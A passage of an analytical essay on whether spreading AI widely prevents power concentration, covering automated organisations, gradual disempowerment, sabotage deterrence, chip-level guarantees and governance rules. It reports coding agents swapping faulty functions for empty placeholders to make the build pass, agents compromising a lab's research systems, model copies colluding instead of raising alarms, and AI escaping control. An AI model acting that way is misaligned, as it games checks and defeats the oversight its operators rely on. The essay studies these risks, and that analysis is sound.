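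These experiments are dated, since they predate AI agents that work for hours. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Hardly any gave people and AI separate parts of the job, which might have worked better. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as texts and images, than at choosing between fixed options. Still, the pattern is a bad sign for augmentation, because AI is overtaking people at more and more tasks.

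The experiments also scored only how well people did the task. An engineer who refuses to build a drone for use against protesters does not improve an accuracy score, and her employer may see her only as a hindrance. But according to the power concentration objection, people like her are one of the main protections against a dictator.

A 2026 project shows how much one person can now do with many agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days, while Sumner closely monitored them. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, and the work cost around $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version inside Anthropic's own coding tool and concluded that it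 was running on millions of devices.

A year is about 33 times as long as 11 days. By the speed formula, people did at most about 3% of the work at human pace, even if the AI's part took no time. So an organisation that keeps people in charge can go much faster than 8.5 times its old speed, at least on a task like this one.

But Sumner contributed more than 3% of what made the project work. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude before it wrote any code. When he started the copies on all the files, they began overwriting one another's work within about two minutes. Later he asked them to get the code to compile into a runnable program, and some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. He fixed both problems by changing the instructions. A fully automated company would have needed an AI system to notice them.

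The task also suited AI unusually well, because the old program showed what the new one should do and over a million automated checks could test whether it did. Nineteen known faults still got through, all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Claude model, so he had reasons to present the project favourably, although he describes its mistakes in detail. He read a lot of the new code but mostly checked that the AI reviewers were working properly. This is still augmentation, but the person supervises a process and can't follow everything it produces.

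People have more to decide in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day a person worked. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system classified the tasks, so that share is rough. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities.

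So in September 2026, an AI company that dismissed its researchers would probably have fallen behind. That could change quickly, since nearly half of those successful tasks needed no help. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, like the engineers' ten days in the drone example. Fortune (2026) describes the company's goal for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

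### If the rivals cannot follow

Even if AI becomes good enough to run the drone company alone, the other nine companies may be unable to copy the defector. Their governments might forbid it, their staff might strike, or they might need a year to rebuild their software around an AI that makes all the decisions.

If its rivals take six months to catch up, the defector can do as much in that time as a rival would in almost three years. By then it may have won the contracts that pay for each company's next generation of drones. It could also spend its profits on more chips, so it would still have an advantage once its rivals matched its speed.

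The danger is greatest if the AI's work is to improve AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the owner would get a decade of progress in a year.

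A defector with that kind of lead could use it without the loyalty of engineers or soldiers, so the danger of singular loyalty raised in the objection could become real. But the defector would still have to turn its research lead into control over everyone else.

### If the rivals follow

If the other nine drone companies also dismiss their engineers, the ten are equal again. None can dominate the others, and the army still has ten suppliers to choose from. But the balance is now between organisations that no longer need people.

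In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something like this could happen to a whole society without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that give it up. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. They also have another reason to replace officials, since an AI system that works as intended won't take bribes, build its own following or object on grounds of conscience.

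Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and these systems depend on people's work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. People spend their wages, so companies have to make things people want.

If AI did most of the work, that dependence would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes to states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to the public. People might still be richer than today, through shares or government payments, while steadily losing influence over the economy's direction. In a worse case, AI-run companies would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

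Kulveit and colleagues accept that the government could protect incomes by taxing the automated companies and sharing out the money, but point out that this would give the government power over people who depended on its payments. Citizens could still vote, but the AI systems that drafted and carried out the laws might be too complicated for them or their representatives to supervise.

Going back to human workers would also get harder over time, because companies have little reason to train people for jobs they expect to automate. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That choice may be sensible for his company, but if every company makes it, fewer people will learn enough to supervise the AI ten years later.

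Gradual disempowerment might not count as extreme power concentration under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which requires one actor or a small group to acquire the power. Power might instead be spread across thousands of competing organisations, none of which could safely stop automating. So the diffusion reply could be right that no augmented person would dominate the rest, but nearly everyone could still end up powerless.

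*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and could use them to block data centres or restrict automation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't show how fast it would work or that voters would fail to stop it. But a country that did stop it would have to worry about rivals that carried on.

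### If the defector loses control

The defector might also lose control of its AI. In a mild case, the AI makes the kind of mistakes that Sumner corrected, and nobody is left to notice them. The drones fail, the army cancels its orders, and the other nine companies conclude that they were right to keep their engineers. This would protect the balance, because the defector would bear the losses from its own recklessness.

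If the AI were more capable, the actor's decision to replace its people might harm others. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, its staff were still able to temporarily shut down the service it used for training and bring it back with much stricter limits. In a company run by copies of one model, the copies that should raise the alarm might be cooperating with the ones causing the problem.

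Hendrycks and colleagues think that anyone who started an intelligence recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. They argue that current safeguards are unreliable and that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself. If the defector's AI escaped and caused a catastrophe, the other nine would suffer too, even if power had been well balanced among them.

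This danger might not discourage defection, even though it should. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

### Why adoption may be slow

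The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products built with it and from the slow spread of those products. Narayanan sees a big gap between a model that does well on tests and a useful product. A drone company that bought an excellent model would still have to connect it to its suppliers and customers. He and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their working time directing and supervising AI systems.

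In 2016, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since started using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

This is good evidence that AI can be useful in a profession for years without replacing it. But even if 99% of companies adopted AI slowly, the remaining 1% could include the defector, the organisation that matters most here. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before it removes a doctor, whereas an AI company can change how it does research without asking anyone outside. Measured by running time, OpenAI's agents did less work than its researchers before June 2026 and three times as much by August.

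*AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a slow change can still differ in kind from earlier ones. Slow adoption would give the nine drone companies time to respond to a defector, but it wouldn't stop all ten from gradually automating, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence.

### Threatening to sabotage a defector

Rivals who don't want to copy a defector could try to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI, as nuclear powers deter one another from launching missiles. If one state began such a project, its rivals would sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already roughly describes the situation between the great powers.

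A rival could begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage the training of a model, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be hard to prevent. A huge underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies could still get in. The researchers want states to agree in advance on what would provoke each kind of attack, and to build data centres far from cities in case they are bombed.

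The threat of sabotage is only useful if rivals notice the project in time. Suppose an automated laboratory makes progress ten times as fast as before. If its rivals need three months to discover this, confirm it and agree on a response, the laboratory will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. Sabotage might then come too late, because the laboratory could have copied its new models elsewhere or used them to protect itself.

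Spy satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show whether people or AI make the decisions inside. A defector could also hide the change by keeping its engineers on the payroll and having each approve 500 designs a day without reading them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was creating dangerous new models, without revealing its secrets. These might catch an intelligence recursion, but they would miss the drone company because it uses the same model as everyone else and has only removed its people.

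Deterrence also protects only those who can make a credible threat. The nine drone companies can't lawfully hack the tenth, so they would have to ask their government to act. If the defector is the government, its citizens can hardly threaten its data centres. A foreign power could, but it might not care how that government treats its own people, as long as the government isn't a threat abroad.

False alarms are another danger. A state that mistook an ordinary AI service for a bid for dominance might attack it and start a war. Waiting for better evidence would make such mistakes less likely but would also give a real defector more time.

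### When one defection is enough

One actor that replaces its people can break the balance in its own favour if all of these conditions hold:

- Its AI can do the last part of the work about as well as people could, including choosing goals and noticing mistakes.
- People were the main thing slowing the work down, and tests, factories, permits and customers don't take their place.
- The extra speed leads to something that decides the contest, such as better weapons or better AI, before the rivals catch up.
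- The rivals can't copy the defector or stop it in the time they have after they notice.
- The defector keeps control of its AI.

A drone company would probably fail the second condition, because it has to test and build its products. An AI company comes closer to meeting all five. Much of its work is software, it can keep its methods secret, and faster research could give it better AI to do more research with. But it needs experiments and chips, and in 2026 it still needed people for many of its longer tasks.

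## Rules that could keep distributed AI in balance

Even if everyone has AI tools, an actor with a better model, more computers or an AI workforce in place of people could still dominate the rest. A supporter of the diffusion reply could accept this and propose adding rules. Which rules make sense depends on whether the aim is to spread power as widely as possible or to stop anyone from dominating.

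Power is decentralised when it has many holders, and balanced when no holder can dominate the rest. Suppose 10,000 people have one unit of strength each and a company has 50,000. That makes 10,001 holders, but the company is five times as strong as everyone else put together. Splitting it into five equal companies would add only four holders, yet none of the five could then overpower the others. (They could still dominate the public if they acted together.)

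In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) argues that free societies need balance, and probably not the most radical decentralisation. He cites James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers", or written limits, would restrain people who wanted power. Madison and his colleagues wanted to set one ambition against another, and they borrowed their language from Newton's physics. Ball points out that in a solar system, moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, rather than all the rocks being scattered as widely as possible. The analogy is imperfect, since the sun has more than 99% of the mass.

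Ball works at OpenAI, though he writes that the views are his own. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people accept less than full decentralisation. But his standard would restrict OpenAI too, because he says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic structure of society.

### Too few holders or too many

Ball thinks a society has the wrong balance if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, or if individuals lack broad access to AI tools and control over them. For some technologies, a society can't minimize both dangers at once.

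Suppose an AI model can design a pathogen that no filter or vaccine would stop, and several laboratories in one country have a copy of the model. Over the next decade, each laboratory has a 1% chance of letting the model reach someone who will release the pathogen. Each also has a 20% chance of being taken over by an aspiring dictator. He needs all of them to dominate the country, because any laboratory he missed could help people resist him.

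| Laboratories with the model | Chance that someone releases the pathogen | Chance that the dictator controls every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 63% | Almost zero |

Three laboratories give the lowest combined risk, just under 4%. The best number would be one if a country cared only about pandemics, and more than three if it cared only about dictators.

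The numbers are invented, and they apply only if the dictator has to capture each laboratory separately. If he could take over all of them with a single government order, the chance of a dictatorship would stay at 20% no matter how many there were, and extra laboratories would only add ways for the model to escape. The leading American AI companies are all subject to the same government, so having several of them protects people from that government less than it seems to.

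An authority also has to stop a fourth laboratory from getting the model. That may be manageable while training such a model costs billions of dollars. If the cost falls, the authority will have to watch many more data centres, or inspect every laboratory that could make the pathogen. It would probably want the strongest AI to find people evading the limit. By then it would have much of the power that the limit was supposed to prevent anyone from having.

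This conflict is much milder where defence works, since nobody needs to ration a tool that repairs web browsers. Ball wants collective action only for a small category of serious risks, and as little of it as possible. He wants AI systems that harm bystanders to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but he also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. He admits that his principles are in tension, and his essay leaves the details to later work.

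### Selling what companies use themselves

One of Cotra's proposals would require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that nobody has a far stronger model than everyone else, as the case for distributing AI assumes. She also considered trying to keep several companies at the same level, but thinks this would be difficult to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work because they would be racing more closely.

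A company could obey this rule by selling the model or by no longer using it. For example, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, the rule would also have stopped it from using that model for its own research. The rule would give companies a commercial reason to make their models safe enough to sell. But a company that badly wanted to use a model might release it with poor safeguards, so narrowing the lead this way could put more dangerous models in circulation.

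The rule also needs more detail. A company could charge $10 million a day for access, so someone would have to decide what counts as a fair price. Customers could use the model but not control it, and those with the most money could run the most copies.

An outside inspector would have to check which models the company was running, including half-trained ones. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but a company hiding a model would cooperate less.

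### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* discusses a similar requirement for AI in government. People can refuse orders, and the aim is to replace that protection when an organisation no longer needs people. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse.

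A president who has lost an election might tell the AI system that runs the state payroll to keep paying his guards. A law-following system can refuse if the highest court has ruled that his term is over. But if he has declared an emergency and his own lawyers say the declaration is valid, the system has to decide whom to believe. Forethought lists questions like this as unsolved, along with which laws the systems should follow and where the requirement to follow them should apply. It also mentions a more modest rule, that AI must not help anyone undermine the constitutional order, but even this would require a judgement about what counts as undermining it.

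AI companies can't easily check how governments use their models, because their contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Forethought therefore wants governments to log their use of AI and preserve the logs as official records, with software that reports suspicious behaviour to courts or legislative committees. It argues that AI systems should be easier to audit than officials, because the systems write out much of their thinking. Such audits help only if what the systems write reflects their actual thinking and the president can't switch off the logging.

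An AI system required to follow the law might also refuse harmless requests, and a country that adopted AI more slowly because of such rules could fall behind a rival. Forethought takes this risk seriously and prefers safeguards that barely slow adoption. Refusals offer less protection when a model's weights are open, because users can retrain the model to comply.

### Several suppliers and better-equipped watchdogs

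Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent companies, so that an AI secretly loyal to one company's executive can't end up in every ministry. Officials could enforce this through ordinary purchasing rules, which makes it one of the easier proposals to start on. Ministries would have to pay for staff who understood several systems, and hackers would have more systems to attack.

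*AI in Government* warns that models from different companies may not be very independent. They often have similar designs and training data, so a ministry could buy from three suppliers and get three models that make the same mistake. Buying from several suppliers probably protects better against a plot inside one company than against an unintended flaw.

Dividing the work can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* reports research that found distinct risks in both centralised and fragmented systems. If one company's AI checks identities and another's pays benefits, each company may blame the other when a family wrongly loses its income.

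Davidson and colleagues also want AI companies to share their strongest systems with more than one part of the state. Without these systems, courts and legislatures will not be able to keep up with the executive's AI. Suppose a defence ministry produces 10 million log entries a month, and a parliamentary committee has 20 staff who each read 200 entries a day. In 20 working days they read 80,000 entries, less than 1% of the total. With a good model, the committee could search all 10 million and have its staff read the suspicious ones.

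Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends reviving or replacing the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress nonpartisan technical advice from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995. Such an office would help legislators understand the models, but they would still need the ministry to hand over its logs. Congress has some leverage to get them, because it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can attach conditions to them.

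### Shared computers and guarantees in the chips

Public computing power would strengthen the premises that wide use brings control and that the same tools give people similar power. Konwinski points out that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can barely access the most advanced systems.

In the earlier example, a newspaper with 40 chips could run two copies of a model while a ministry ran 200. If a public computing centre lent the newspaper another 360 chips, it could run 20 copies, and the ministry's advantage would shrink from hundredfold to tenfold. Taxpayers would pay for the chips, and nobody would have to force a company to do anything. But the newspaper would be investigating the government that owned its computers. The arrangement would be safer if several universities or regional governments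 owned the centres, because no single minister could then shut them all down.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building guarantees into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

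With such chips, an American company could put a model in another country's data centre and encrypt it so that it ran only there. The other country could use the model privately, and the company couldn't withdraw it. The company would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would have protected the customers who lost Fable 5 overnight, but it wouldn't have given them the right to change the model or receive a newer one.

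The same processor could enforce rules on everyone's chips, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several major states would have to approve each rule, and that certain uses should always remain possible, which they compare to a bill of rights. For example, a small cluster, or an approved model with its safeguards in place, would keep running even if the authorities refused to renew the owner's licence.

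A permanent right to use an approved model is risky because nobody could reliably revoke it if people discovered a year later that the model could help to make a weapon. The processor also can't distinguish someone looking for flaws in a program to repair them from someone looking to exploit them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind could be abused, that it would probably cover only the largest concentrations of computing power, and that a very secure version could take several years to develop.

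Countries that need access sooner may have to bargain for it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, told 80,000 Hours that American AI labs want close ties with established industries abroad because those industries offer money, data and a place in larger supply chains. His interviewer suggested that countries like Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could bargain this way fairly easily. A country with less to offer can't protect itself this way.

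### A head start for defenders

Giving defenders early access to AI models, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does for software maintainers, is meant to help them withstand attacks, which the case for distributed AI assumes they can do. This conflicts with Cotra's rule that companies must sell what they use, unless the head start is short. Even a 30-day head start could matter if AI progress became ten times as fast.

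The US government adopted a version of this idea in an executive order of 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies had to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The stated goal was to give trusted partners early access so they could strengthen their defences. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners received it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

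The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within weeks OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together gave the president control over which models the public could use and when. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

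The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects to the secrecy. Before an election, a president could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner and leave out the other party's, and nobody outside would know. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a rule for protecting hospitals and software could help one side dominate in this way. The organisation wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule restrictions.

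### Dividing the power to restrict AI

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI regardless of public opinion. AI depends on huge data centres and on companies that need the government's goodwill, so it is easier to control than the printing press, which spread partly because no ruler was strong enough to stop it. A government that controlled the chips could also use its best AI to detect other people's attempts to build their own, so its control might last.

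He concludes that people should try to shape this control rather than hope to avoid it. He wants to divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. This proposal responds to the trade-off in the pathogen example, where somebody has to limit the number of laboratories without becoming a dictator, but it doesn't repair any single premise.

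The drawbacks of dividing the decision among several bodies depend on the voting rule. Suppose an intelligence agency, a civilian regulator and a legislative committee all consider requests to restrict a model. Each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of rejecting a justified one.

| Who has to agree | Abusive requests that pass | Justified requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
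| One body alone | 20% | 10% |
| Two of the three | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27% |

Requiring two votes out of three prevents more abuse than relying on one body, and it blocks fewer of the restrictions that people need. Requiring all three almost eliminates abuse but blocks more than a quarter of needed restrictions. These figures hold only if the three bodies judge independently. If the president appoints both the head of the agency and the regulator, and his party runs the committee, the three may act as one.

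Dividing authority also slows decisions, which could be a serious problem during an outbreak or a large cyberattack. An article in War on the Rocks suggests a narrow emergency power with written reasons, strict time limits and review by judges. It also suggests separating the job of testing models from the power to act on the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a similar emergency power, and its whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes a government defend its powers again, although a frightened legislature may simply renew them.

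### What people have already built

Some alternatives to concentrated AI don't need new laws. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a survey by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives, and covered nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale model training remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else. They also found that these alternatives don't need to match frontier systems, and that most fall outside the safety debate, which focuses on a few frontier systems.

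This is encouraging for people who want control over the AI they use every day. A clinic that needs help with appointments can run its own modest model without needing the best one. But the organisation favours decentralisation, and the builders of three of the systems wrote their own case studies. A system can also work well without many people using it. The things that remain concentrated also matter most in a struggle with a leading AI company or government.

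Training could eventually become less concentrated too. According to an opinion piece in Fair Observer, projects that train models on computers in many places instead of one data centre are catching up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has acknowledged their progress but said they remain behind the frontier. According to the same piece, Google DeepMind is developing the technique for its own use. A company that trains a model across many sites still decides what the model does.

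### Who can restrain the leader

Most of these rules need an enforcer, which seems to recreate the problem they are meant to solve. The leading company or government can ignore an enforcer weaker than itself, but a stronger one could become the dominant actor, and someone else would then have to restrain it.

Weak enforcement is already a problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a US government centre to test new models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The test would therefore restrain companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with them. California's SB 53 covers risks of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Just Security notes that it requires companies to report what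 they are doing about such risks but doesn't make them stop.

Strong enforcement can give a government too much power, as the secret control of model releases in 2026 showed. Reporting rules don't solve this if the government receiving the reports is the one abusing its power. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* argues that transparency laws last only as long as the institutions behind them, and points to a company that was excluded from federal contracts because it kept safeguards for civilians.

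Supporters of rules can reply that people should agree on them before anyone has a decisive lead. In late 2026 the laboratory with the best public model kept changing, so none could be sure of winning, and each had some reason to accept limits on whichever one did. Governments could still give orders to companies, and officials would still carry out the decisions of courts and legislatures. At this stage no single enforcer has to be stronger than everyone else combined, because several actors can together enforce the rules against any one of them that breaks them.

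*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds that governments need a long time to build the capacity to regulate AI well, so waiting until the dangers are certain may leave too little time. But rules written early can go out of date. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* argues that the technology would overtake detailed requirements almost as soon as legislators passed them. Letting a regulator change the details would address this, but the regulator would gain more power the more it was allowed to change.

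An early agreement also has to survive the moment when someone gets ahead. Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to ask when states would keep an agreement to limit AI. They found it could be stable on three conditions:

- A state that broke the agreement would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race.
- The participants believed that a race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- They thought winning would be less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance.

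A rough calculation shows why the first condition matters so much. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, and defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0. At the limits of all three conditions, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.01 (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5), so the state has almost nothing to gain. If a lead in AI raises its chance of winning from 75% to 95%, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.28. A state that signed in good faith while it was level with its rivals might therefore break the agreement after pulling ahead.

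Rules built into chips would be harder for a leader to escape, because it would first need to build or obtain new chips, and its rivals could use that time to respond. But if such chips take several years to develop, they may not be ready by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Purchasing rules, outside audits and better tools for courts could be in place earlier, but a leader could also abandon them more quickly.

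A head of government is the hardest leader to restrain, because he commands many of the people who would enforce the rules. Forethought suggests preparing a plan now for any future government-controlled AI project, since officials will probably design such a project in a crisis and use whatever template is available. The plan would include outside audits, an expiry date, guaranteed access for others and a board with several kinds of members. A president could still ignore the board, which would then need judges, civil servants and soldiers willing to act on its decision.
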